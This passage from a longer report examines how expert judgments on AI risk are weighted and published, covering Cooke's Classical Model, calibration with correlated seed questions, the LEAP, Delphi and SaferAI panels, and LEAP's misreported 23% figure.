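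The analyst sets the cut-off, α, by trying different values, scoring each resulting pool on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeping the pool with the highest product of calibration and information. In one variant, the weights also change from question to question, so experts have less influence on questions where they give wide ranges.

The cut-off is meant to encourage honesty. Cooke proved that under this rule experts maximize their expected weight in the long run, meaning over a large number of seeds, only by stating what they believe. But the 45 published studies that Calleo (2026) reanalyzes in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* had between 7 and 21 seeds each, with a median of 10.

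### One figure with an audit trail

Cooke and Goossens list four principles for any scientific method of combining expert judgments. The method should test experts against reality, encourage them to state their true opinions, and treat them as equals until they have been scored. It should also be accountable, which means that all the data, including the experts' names and assessments, should be open to peer review, and competent reviewers should be able to reproduce the results.

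Published studies list the experts' names and qualifications separately from their answers and scores, which are labeled only with codes such as "Expert 4". Outsiders can recompute every weight, move the cut-off or switch to equal weights, but they can't find out which expert gave which answers. The client who paid for the study can get the names. Cooke and Goossens suggest that if a client asks who gave the "crazy" answers, the analyst should reply that the client owns the data and can have the name, but should first consider whether knowing it will help. Analysts record every expert's reasoning but only sometimes publish it.

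A study of Dutch office rents shows how much readers can learn from such a record. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts answered 16 seed questions. The first portfolio manager had a calibration score of 0.33 and received all the weight. One of the risk analysts gave the most concentrated answers and scored 0.00006. Cooke and Goossens print these results under labels such as "Portfol1" and recompute the pool with each expert and each seed left out in turn. For eight of the 16 seeds, leaving out that one question changed the pool about as much as the experts differed from one another, so the result depended heavily on the choice of seeds.

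The calibration score does not measure how close the medians are to the true values. The equally weighted pool scored just 0.06 because only 4 of the 16 true rents were above its medians, but those medians were slightly closer to the true rents than the first manager's were.

Cooke and Goossens distinguish three things a panel might aim for. The first is a census of opinion in the field. They quote US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance on earthquake hazards, under which an outlier on a panel of five might deserve a weight of 1/100 rather than 1/5 if the goal is to represent the whole community. The second is political consensus, in which each interest group supplies the same number of experts and all experts have equal weight. The third, which the Classical Model aims for, is what Cooke calls rational consensus. The members agree on the method before they know the result, and they don't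 have to adopt the result as their own belief. A member who dislikes the result can withdraw only by showing that the procedure violated a necessary condition that nobody had mentioned before.

This is a good defense against members who object to a figure because it hurts their business. It works less well against a member who agreed to the seeds in good faith and later decides they tested the wrong skill. It also leaves open whose opinion the figure is. Cooke, interviewed by Nane and Hanea (2021) in *Building on Foundations*, answers that it is the probability of any rational person who happens to agree with it. That is logically fine, but it won't satisfy an official who wants someone to defend the figure. The analyst can defend the procedure and each expert their own answers, but no one has to defend the figure itself.

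### How well the weights work

Cooke and Goossens compared combined scores (calibration times information) on the seeds that determined the weights. In 27 of the 45 panels, the weighted pool scored better than both the equally weighted pool and the best single expert. In another 15, one expert received all the weight, so a third of the panels published one person's judgment as the group figure. The equally weighted pool scored best in one panel, and the best single expert in two.

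*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to a later study of 49 panels, reports that only 140 of 530 experts pass the calibration test at the usual 5% threshold. The best and worst experts' scores on the same panel generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more. Equally weighted pools are still surprisingly well calibrated, because when overconfident experts disagree, their pool is wide and the truth often falls inside it. In the 45 older panels, 7 of the equally weighted pools had calibration scores of 5% or less, compared with 12 of the best experts. However, wide pools are less informative.

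Testing a pool on the seeds that set its weights gives it an unfair advantage, so later studies held some seeds back. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 panels in 2017, and Cooke and colleagues extended the work to 49 panels in 2019. They calculated weights from about 80% of a panel's seeds, scored the pools on the rest, and averaged the results over all such splits. The weighted pool had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the weighted pool would win at least 42 panels about once in 5.5 million tries.

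The advantage came from narrower ranges. The weighted pools were less well calibrated on the held-back seeds, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted pools. Someone who needs a precise estimate would probably accept that trade, but someone who mostly wants to avoid nasty surprises, such as a catastrophe planner, might not.

Neither score measures how close a median is to the true value, so Cooke and colleagues checked this separately. The error from averaging the experts' medians was about 1.6 times that of the weighted pool's median and about 1.3 times that of the equally weighted pool's median. By this measure, weighting reduced the error by a little under a fifth compared with equal weights, and the rest of the improvement over averaging medians came from pooling whole distributions.

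The researchers also tested whether the differences between experts are just luck. If they are, shuffling the answers among a panel's members should produce imaginary experts who score about as well as the real ones. They shuffled each panel's answers 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. Chance would produce two or three such panels, so some experts are better calibrated than others.

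Accurate experts are harder to identify from a handful of questions. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues tested 20 experts on 16 seed questions, whose answers were known, and calculated the weights from every possible set of 13. Eight experts received weight from at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on the set. The researchers accept that tests like theirs validate the method in general and not any particular weighted pool.

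### Critics and replies

The best-known critic is Robert Clemen, whose earlier review of forecasting research favored simple averages. Cooke told Nane and Hanea that Clemen reanalyzed 14 panels in 2008 by leaving out one seed at a time, calculating the weights from the others, and testing the pool on the missing seed. Performance weights did better in only 9 of the 14 panels, which could easily be chance.

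Cooke confirmed Clemen's numbers but argues that the test is biased. An expert whose ten true values fell 2, 3, 3 and 2 into the four bins has a calibration score of 0.10. Leaving out one of the four surprises raises the score to 0.27, while leaving out one of the six other values lowers it to 0.06. The expert therefore has more influence on the questions they got badly wrong. This seems a fair objection, and holding back a larger share of the seeds reduces the problem. Cooke cites a 2014 study that tried every possible split of the seeds in 62 panels, where performance weights won in 72% of panels. The share rises to 78% when the weights come from 80% of the seeds, and to 84% with more recent panels included.

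Cooke sets aside several other unfavorable studies because their software gave very different scores from the standard program. He may well be right about the software, but excluding these studies means that much of the favorable evidence comes from the method's developers or from people who checked their code with them. The method also optimizes the same score that decides most of these comparisons. However, the data are public, and anyone can rerun the tests.

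Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) ran a small comparison from outside the group, reported in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. Three specialists in motor neuron disease answered ten seed questions alone, then again in a discussion that followed the Sheffield method. The agreed answers did best on two of three accuracy scores, and the Classical Model did best on the third. This doesn't settle which method is better, because there was only one panel of three and the discussion gave them a second chance to think about the questions.

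In the study by Williams and colleagues, one specialist gave answers very different from the others' on the four questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. The Classical Model gave this specialist no weight. Without those four questions, the specialist would have received 45%, the largest share on the panel. The specialist's answers moved closer to the others' in the discussion, which suggests trouble with the scale more than ignorance of the disease. The discussion fixed this problem without excluding the specialist. The paper also reports an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments, far more than any panel will make. However, the differences that the Classical Model relies on are usually much larger.

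Another worry is that the method discards too much. *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2016) argues that experts with zero weight are not "rejected", because a smaller group has already captured what they know. That can't always be true, because if the only member who expects a catastrophe gets no weight, no one else on the panel supplies that view. In Calleo's simulations of eight experts and 20 seeds, weighted pools with an optimized cut-off did at best 6% better than equal weights on new questions, and sometimes slightly worse. Weighted pools with no cut-off did 14% to 19% better. This evidence favors using the weights without a cut-off. In real panels, however, Cooke and colleagues found that the advantage over equal weights was largest when one expert had all the weight, though they used a different measure of success.

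Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to using equal weights if a client prefers them, as long as the equally weighted pool is acceptably calibrated.

### Seeds that share a cause

The calibration formula treats seeds as independent tests, which they often are not. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 5% chance of a global boom and answers ten questions about next year's growth, each for a different country. The boom arrives, and all ten true values land above the expert's 95% quantiles. T is then 59.9 and the calibration score is less than one in a trillion, even though the expert was surprised by only one event, to which they had given a 5% chance.

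In Calleo's simulations with strongly related seeds, perfectly calibrated experts scored below 5% in 14% of cases with 10 seeds and in 68% of cases with 100. The distortion grew with more seeds because the formula treated each one as independent evidence. Calleo's simplest correction divides T by a "design effect", the number of seeds divided by the number of independent seeds that would carry the same information.

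The correction can change the weights substantially. Suppose the ten seeds in the earlier example carry only as much information as five. The careful expert's score rises from 0.83 to 0.93, and the overconfident expert's from 0.002 to 0.057. With the same information scores as before and no cut-off, the overconfident expert's share of the weight rises from 1.3% to 28%.

Correlation between seeds also limits how much extra seeds can add. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least ρ, the whole set is worth at most 3.68/ρ independent seeds, however many it contains. That limit is about 15 when ρ is 0.25 and about 7 when ρ is 0.5.

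The effect looks moderate in real studies. Calleo examined three panels, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil and economic growth. Each panel's seed questions covered the same kinds of quantity in several regions and periods. The panels had 21, 18 and 20 seeds, which carried about as much information as 11, 13 and 11 independent ones, although these estimates vary a good deal with how the connections between seeds are modeled. Assuming a design effect of 2 moves more than 5% of the weight in 44% of the 45 published studies, but changes the top expert in only 9%.

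Calleo's correction makes the scores fairer but doesn't improve the pooled forecasts. In the simulations, pools built on corrected scores did about as well as the ordinary ones or slightly worse, because most of the experts who had unfairly lost weight would have added little to the forecasts. The correction also can't compensate for a weak panel. All 15 experts in the political violence study scored below 0.001, yet one received 98% of the weight. The correction raised that expert's score to 0.047.

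Shared causes weaken the evidence for performance weights too. If all of a panel's seeds reflect the same boom, an expert who happened to expect it will score well both on the seeds used to set the weights and on those held back for testing. Calleo recommends putting related seeds in the same set when splitting them.

### Seeds for a panel on AI

Cooke and Goossens think that expert judgment suits a problem only if scientific theories and measurements are relevant to it, even though nobody can measure the quantity of interest itself. The toxicity of a chemical to humans qualifies because laboratories test the chemical on animals, but the wishes of a god do not. Cooke and Goossens advise analysts who can't find relevant seed variables to give up on rational consensus and settle for a census or a political consensus.

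Seed questions can test experts on some parts of AI risk. Panels have used the Classical Model for information security, terrorism, and the doses at which biological weapons harm people. Modeling an AI-assisted biological attack requires a dose-response curve, and experts on dose response can answer seed questions about it.

For the parts that concern AI itself, the obvious seed questions are about next year's benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, the number of advanced chips in use and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. LEAP already asks for quantiles on some questions like these, so it could calculate calibration scores as the outcomes become known.

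But all of these quantities depend on the pace of AI progress. If progress speeds up, most of them will be higher than expected, and an expert who expected a slower year will miss on many seed questions at once. Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated recent progress could mean that most forecasters are biased, or that their forecasts were reasonable and something unlikely happened. As Calleo explains, a single set of outcomes can't fully distinguish between these explanations. Twenty questions about AI progress in 2027 may therefore provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

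Performance weights can move the group figure further than any choice of pooling rule. For the earlier panel of five, the figure ranged from 4.4% to 17.2% depending on the rule. If one member receives all the weight, as happened in a third of Cooke and Goossens's panels, the figure becomes that member's estimate, which could be as low as 0.1% or as high as 60%. If the people who expect fast progress also expect disaster, a year of fast progress could shift weight to them and raise the estimate several times over, and a slow year could reverse the change, without any new evidence about whether anyone can control advanced AI.

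Skill at forecasting progress may also be weak evidence of skill at judging the other premises. In the earlier example, Expert A expected vast progress and trusted people to control the result, while Expert B believed the reverse. If A does better on seeds about progress, the weighted pool moves to A's view on control as well, and its probability that control fails drops from 50% to 10%, though nobody has tested A on control. An analyst could look for separate seeds on control, such as how often new safeguards survive their first month of attacks, and weight each premise by its own seeds. However, Dietrich and List showed that using different weights for different premises can conflict with other reasonable requirements.

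Cooke has a standard reply to doubts about whether seeds are relevant. He asks Nane and Hanea whether they would give equal weight, on the questions that matter, to an expert who was accurate and informative on the seeds and one who was massively overconfident. Most people would say no for water levels in a flood, but the answer is less clear for human extinction. Overconfidence is probably a fairly general habit, so it seems reasonable to discount someone whose 90% ranges miss six times out of ten. It doesn't follow that, on the question of how governments will respond to an AI disaster, the best forecaster of benchmark scores deserves hundreds of times more influence than a colleague. Seeds can also fail within a single field. In a study of space debris, the seeds were the numbers of tracked fragments that entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge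 and assumed steady growth, while the real numbers varied almost at random.

Experts' accuracy is also hard to test when probabilities are very low. The Classical Model normally asks experts for quantiles of a quantity, such as a water level, but a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Cooke and Goossens describe a version for events, in which experts sort them into probability bins such as 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. These bins are too coarse to separate 0.1% from 2%, and finer ones would need a very large number of seed questions. If 100 independent events each have a 2% chance of happening, there is a 13% chance that none of them will, so seeing none happen would not show that an expert who says 0.1% is right and one who says 2% is wrong.

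Performance weights are therefore more promising for the individual steps of an AI risk model than for the final probability of catastrophe. A panel that uses them should choose seed questions whose answers have different causes, such as questions about computer security incidents, legislation, public opinion and AI progress. It should also record which questions are related, so that others can estimate how many independent tests they amount to, and publish the equally weighted pool beside the performance-weighted one. The weights hardly matter if the two results are close, but if they differ by a factor of ten, readers can use the coded answers to see which experts and seed questions made the difference.

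## Publishing the spread of forecasts without names

Published Classical Model studies print each expert's answers under a code. The large panels on AI risk mostly publish summaries instead, and the choice of summary determines what readers can check. These panels usually give a median or a mean, sometimes a range, and a few unnamed quotations.

Three recent projects do this differently. LEAP surveys a standing panel about once a month. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see everyone's anonymous answers in between. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, asked experts for the inputs to models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling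 of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares the experts' answers with those of language models.

| | LEAP | Delphi study | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 339 experts in the first three surveys, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public | 272 experts, of whom 34 to 163 rated each risk | Human experts on one ransomware model, plus language models |
| Main risk question | Will AI cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years? | How likely is each of 24 risks to cause more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030? | How much would a given AI capability change each factor in an attack? |
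| Summary statistic | Median | Mean | Median, at the discussion stage |
| Spread | Quartiles and deciles in full reports, but medians only in the text of the June 2026 post | Average distributions, and confidence intervals around the means | Comparisons of how much experts differ on each type of factor |
| Individual answers | Unnamed quotations | De-identified, with a statement that all data are public | Some unusual answers, described without names |

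### Surveys before LEAP

Earlier surveys mostly questioned a new group of people each time. The research group AI Impacts, for example, asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would outperform humans at every task. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median answer was 2061 in the survey published in 2018 and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

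Many researchers probably did change their minds, but the two medians can't show how much of the 14-year shift came from people revising their views and how much from different people answering. LEAP can separate the two because it questions the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that when LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, the average forecast of the experts who had answered both times rose by only 0.20 on a ten-level scale. Yet about a quarter of the matched experts and superforecasters had moved by more than a full level, some up and some down. Comparing two averages without linking each person's answers would have hidden most of that movement.

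The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and superforecasters to make forecasts and then try to persuade each other. In July 2023 the institute announced that superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts at 6%, and that the two groups differed most on AI. A single figure for all participants would have hidden that gap. Debate generally didn't close it, which is one reason Murphy and colleagues left discussion out of LEAP. They also require panelists to answer all or nearly all of the questions, so that the group behind each median varies less between questions.

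### How much of the spread is disagreement

A LEAP survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Experts receive $2,000 for participating for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy. For most quantities, such as AI's share of electricity use, they give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile.

Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each expert's three numbers and combine the curves in a linear pool. They then divide the pool's variance into two parts:

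total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose one expert expects a value of 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and another expects 30 with a standard deviation of 10. Their variances average (25 + 100) / 2 = 62.5, and the variance of their means is 100. The total variance is 162.5, of which 62% comes from disagreement between the experts and 38% from their own uncertainty.

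Across all the questions in the first three surveys that allowed this calculation, disagreement accounted for 51% of the variance and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the pool's standard deviation was 22 percentage points, and disagreement accounted for 47% of the variance. The standard deviation would have been about 15 points from disagreement alone and about 16 from the experts' own uncertainty alone. For the same question about 2025, disagreement accounted for only 35% of the variance. Both uncertainty and disagreement increase as experts look further ahead, but disagreement increases faster.

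A reader who sees only a typical expert's uncertainty will therefore underestimate the total uncertainty. For work hours in 2030, the median expert's middle range was 9% to 28%, while the middle range of the pooled forecasts was 7.3% to 34.6%.

The split is approximate. LEAP collects no percentiles below the 25th or above the 75th, so the shape of the fitted curve determines the tails, and variance depends heavily on the tails. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails. They also cite research showing that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated, so the pool describes the range of opinion better than it predicts the outcome. The split also does not cover the probability of an AI catastrophe, for which each expert gives a single number. On that question, readers need the range of answers to see how much the experts disagree.

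Profession explains little of the disagreement. *Introducing LEAP* compares computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on each question that bears on AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. Publishing a separate median for each profession therefore does little to explain why experts disagree. The institute plans to look for "schools of thought", groups of people who give similar answers across many questions. That requires linking each person's answers across questions, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis from quartiles.

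The written reasons can be more useful than the quartiles. In the second survey, the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 25% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040. A quarter of the experts expected 10% or less, and a quarter expected at least 50%. Some of this spread came from different interpretations of the question. The reasons, which LEAP published without names, show that most people with high forecasts interpreted "AI-discovered" broadly, while those with low forecasts tended to doubt that older statistical tools would count. A better definition could reduce the spread even if the experts' views about drugs stayed the same.

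### Why the AI share needs linked answers

LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, covered smaller disasters as well as the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

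The median forecast for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow AI progress, compared with 1%, 5% and 10% with rapid progress. Experts attributed a median of about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI with slow progress, compared with two-thirds with rapid progress.

The institute had to calculate this share person by person. Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 12%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 14%, 15% and 40%. The medians are 10% and 15%, as in LEAP's rapid scenario, and dividing one by the other gives 67%. But the true median share depends on which answers belong to the same person:

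| AI catastrophe | Any catastrophe, one possible matching | AI's share | Any catastrophe, another possible matching | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 13% | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 40% | 25% | 14% | 71% |
| 12% | 14% | 86% | 15% | 80% |
| **Median share** | | **25%** | | **71%** |

Because the six answers are the same in both cases, readers could not tell whether the typical member attributes a quarter of the risk to AI or most of it, even if the panel published every answer in two separate lists. To show which is true, the panel would have to keep each member's two answers together under a code, or at least publish the distribution of the shares members attribute to AI.

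The same problem affects a more prominent claim in the institute's post, that rapid progress makes an AI catastrophe roughly five times as likely as slow progress does. Five is the ratio of the medians for 2100, 10% and 2%, and also of those for 2050. For 2030 the ratio is about 12. A typical expert may not expect a fivefold increase. Some experts may think the pace of progress hardly matters while others expect a twentyfold increase, and readers couldn't tell this from the two medians. The institute has each expert's linked answers, so it could report the median increase, as it did for AI's share of the risk.

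The share also depends on what experts count as a catastrophe caused by AI. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave it a low share treated the other dangers as substantial risks of their own. If an AI-assisted attack started a nuclear war, some experts might count it as an AI catastrophe and others as a nuclear one.

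### The Delphi study's changing panel

The Delphi study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In each round, experts rated each risk by spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Before the second and third rounds, they saw histograms of the group's answers and unsigned written reasons, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 participants, 214 finished all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues hoped that anonymity would reduce the influence of high-status members and the pressure to conform.

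Assuming that companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risk, the experts' mean estimates of the chance of catastrophe within five years were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the centralization of power. Assuming cost-effective measures, the first two means fell to 12% and the third to 11%.

Each mean comes with a 95% confidence interval, which describes how precisely the study estimates the average. Readers could easily mistake it for the range that contains most experts' answers, but it shrinks as more people answer, however much they disagree. For dangerous capabilities, the mean is 21.5% and the interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. If 100 experts rated this risk, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below zero, a standard deviation larger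 than the mean suggests that many experts gave low answers and some gave very high ones. The median would then be lower than the mean, perhaps much lower.

Saeri and colleagues confirm that disagreement about severity was greatest in the tails. Most experts agreed on a middling level of expected harm but differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, and these were the figures that attracted the most attention. The experts agreed much more on other questions, such as whether AI users are highly vulnerable to a given risk.

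They also come from a different group of experts for each risk, because participants rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The study's main finding is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) attributes this to "a panel of 272 experts", but no more than 163 of them contributed to any one of the 18 figures. With 34 raters, a single expert who moves from zero to 100% raises the mean by about three points, enough to move an estimate from 8% to 11%.

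Letting people rate only the risks they know about is sensible, but it may select for more worried raters, since specialists may be especially concerned about their own subjects, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. They also asked everyone on the panel which three risks concerned them most, and the results differed somewhat from the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the panel's concerns but twentieth in severity.

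Different definitions of catastrophe explain much of the gap between this study and LEAP, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was only 1% even with rapid progress. In the Delphi study, $100 billion in financial losses counts as a catastrophe, while LEAP requires the deaths of about 800 million people. LEAP's question about smaller disasters, which covers any AI-driven event that kills 50 people, is a closer match. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, though the product of two medians is only a rough guide. The Delphi experts still seem more worried, since their study puts the chance of far greater harm at 10% or more for each of 18 separate risks.

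Most of the study's participants agreed to be named as authors or in the acknowledgments, but not beside their answers. Readers can see who took part and where they work, but not whether people at AI companies gave lower estimates than the others. Saeri and colleagues argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting only totals limits the influence of individual interests. This does stop one person from dominating the discussion, but an expert with a financial stake can skew an anonymous estimate as easily as a named one, and readers can't tell when that happens.

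The paper also states that all of its data are public on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers share files. If each row keeps one person's ratings together, the study has in effect published coded estimates, and outsiders could check, for instance, whether the experts who fear dangerous capabilities also fear the centralization of power. If the files contain only totals for each risk, outsiders can redraw the charts but can't compare one expert's ratings across risks.

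Publishing complete rows could reveal who gave which ratings, because the list of participants is public. Only about 57 of the 272 came from outside Europe and North America, and the panel covered 37 countries. If a row included a person's country, employer type and choice of risks, a colleague could probably work out whose it was. A team that has promised anonymity could remove the country and employer and still keep each person's ratings together.

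### Cyberattack models and simulated experts

SaferAI's procedure keeps more of the individual reasoning. It follows the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the whole risk model alone, estimates every factor in it at several levels of AI capability, and writes down a reason for each estimate. The researchers then collect the answers and use the medians to find factors the experts disagree on. The group discusses these factors, and each expert makes a second estimate in private.

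The capability levels come from benchmark tasks. Experts estimated, for example, how many more criminals could attack small companies, and how much more often they would succeed, if an AI system could solve a particular hacking exercise. They differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, than on probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* attributes this partly to real uncertainty about what success on a benchmark means for real attacks. Estimates of quantities can also vary more because they have no upper limit, whereas probabilities can't exceed 100%. Publishing the spread for each factor is more helpful than doing so only for the final risk, because it shows where better evidence would reduce the disagreement most.

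The individual answers also revealed likely mistakes. One expert seems to have overlooked the starting value for a factor and gave a number three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, although the other answers followed the expected pattern in which harder tasks imply a larger effect. A group median would have hidden these answers, but the researchers could compare each person's answers and ask the experts whether they meant what they wrote.

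They also measured how far each expert's uncertainty reflected disagreement with the group. An expert scores well by giving wide ranges when far from the consensus and narrow ranges when close to it. A low score may mean that the expert was careless, or that they had good reasons to reject the consensus and were confident in them. This ambiguity is a reason to read the expert's written explanation before discounting the answer.

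Human experts are scarce and expensive, and few know both AI development and a field such as malware. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, gives these as reasons for interest in simulating experts with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a panel in which a language model plays each expert, based on a description of that expert's background, and another plays the mediator. The simulated experts give estimates, ranges and reasons over several rounds, and a program combines their final answers.

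In such a panel, "Expert 4" stands for a specific model version, a written persona, the evidence in its instructions, the messages from earlier rounds and some random variation. Publishing only the persona, such as "a malware analyst with twenty years of experience", would mislead readers, because no such analyst gave the estimate. A useful attribution would name the model and its version, reproduce the instructions and the full exchange, and identify the people who chose the personas, since only they can answer for the result.

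A simulated panel has no privacy to protect, so its organizers have little excuse for publishing only a summary. *Scalable Delphi* points out that because all the inputs are explicit, anyone can repeat the exercise with one controlled change. A critic could replace one persona or remove one piece of evidence and see how the estimate changes, which is impossible with a human panel. This makes errors easier to trace, as long as the same version of the model remains available.

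The spread is harder to interpret when one model plays all the experts. Ten personas played by the same model share the same training, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, and their disagreement may reflect the wording of the personas more than real uncertainty about cyberattacks. If fifty of them were added to a panel of five people, the median would in effect be the model's estimate, even if the panel was published as "55 experts". Reporting the human and simulated estimates separately would be better. Participants in the workshop also doubted that simulation would work for technical and novel questions about AI risk. AutoElicit, one of the tools they discussed, had passed its tests on structured tasks such as classifying patients, but the factors in an AI risk model are often much more ambiguous.

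### A vote share reported as a probability

The wording of a question can change the answer enormously. In research that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds and given examples such as being struck by lightning. A published spread is therefore of limited use without the exact question.

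LEAP's mistake of November 2025 is a good test of how much publishing the question helps. The institute reported a predicted vote share of 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress. Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then showed that the original report had mixed up three questions. The main text described the figure as the chance that progress would be rapid, and a footnote described it as the chance that panelists would choose the rapid scenario. The survey question was what share of panelists would choose that scenario.

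Suppose an expert thinks there's a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 90% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. LEAP scores forecasts of that share by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the probability-weighted average, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. If LEAP scored by absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, even though the expert's belief about AI hadn't changed.

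With the same assumptions about the panel, the reverse calculation implies that an expert who answers 23% believes there's only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who misread the question and gave the probability of rapid progress believes that chance is 23%. The published average probably mixes both kinds of answer, in unknown proportions.

Researchers from the institute asked the question this way because nobody can objectively settle in 2030 which scenario came true, but the institute can count the panelists' votes and reward the people who predicted them best. A stubborn panelist also has to predict what colleagues will think, which may be more informative than the panelist's own view. titotal replied that one question can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel, and proposed asking for both. The researchers also said that the error had little effect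 on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepted this but noted that few of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress as a whole, and that the launch post had used this result twice. Both points seem right, since the experts did expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies on several other measures, but people were especially likely to quote this number.

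The institute released the report on 10 November and had corrected it by early December. The critics succeeded because the full question was in an appendix, on page 104. If the institute had published only its summary of the results, outsiders would have had no reason to doubt the "23% chance".

But readers could only detect the error from the published wording, not recover what the panelists believed, and titotal concluded that the result will always need a caveat. The best evidence that people had misread the question came from David Mathers, a superforecaster who admitted on the forum that he had. The institute could look for other cases in the reasons that panelists wrote beside their answers. Someone who explained why rapid progress was unlikely, without mentioning the other panelists, may well have been answering the wrong question. Publishing those reasons next to the numbers, with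 codes instead of names, would let outsiders estimate how common this was.

Bouchard also objected that even the slowest scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that panelists couldn't choose anything slower. The institute replied that it had asked panelists for the best match, so the slowest scenario also covered slower worlds, and agreed to state this when reporting the results. It remains unclear whether the scenarios nudged panelists toward higher expectations, but an experiment that gave half the panel a slower option could test this.

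An automatically generated summary below the corrected launch post still contains the uncorrected claim that experts "assign only a 23% chance" to very rapid progress. By spring 2026, the institute was wording a similar question more clearly, asking for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gave 80%. Unlike the 23%, this figure is a probability, though it is still a prediction about the panel.

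### A date without the reasons behind it

The other dispute concerned a figure from forecasts, published in February 2026, of when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. Nobody said the figure was wrong. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The institute's blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

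Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the full report explained these dates very differently. Many forecasters had written that the test favors AI because it compares new systems with a human score from 2024, asks many questions about data-rich subjects such as weather and sports, and is taken by so many systems that one might eventually pass by luck. A forecaster who expects AI to win in 2028 for these reasons may not think highly of AI's judgment.

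The complaint is somewhat overstated, since the blog post did say that the significance of the achievement was debated, though not why. Good Judgment also sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how people interpret the result. But the complaint's main point is sound, because an early date can come from confidence in AI or from doubts about the test, and a median doesn't show which. One more sentence in the post would have been enough to clarify this.

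Good Judgment could make its case because the institute had published the longer explanation and the anonymous reasons alongside the post. The superforecasters themselves were in a more awkward position, because a member of an anonymous panel who thinks a summary misrepresents the group can complain privately to the organizers but has to give up anonymity to object publicly.

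## Recorded dissent in joint reports

Those superforecasters had no official place to publish an objection. A joint report can provide one, in the form of a recorded dissent.

How much readers learn from a dissent depends on the panel's rules. A panel may let every member record a dissent, or only the governments that appointed them. Dissenters who write their own objections can explain which premise they reject, whereas a chair who summarizes an objection may soften it. If the report names the dissenter or their institution, readers can look up the dissenter's expertise and interests. More people will see a dissent next to the disputed claim than one in an annex.

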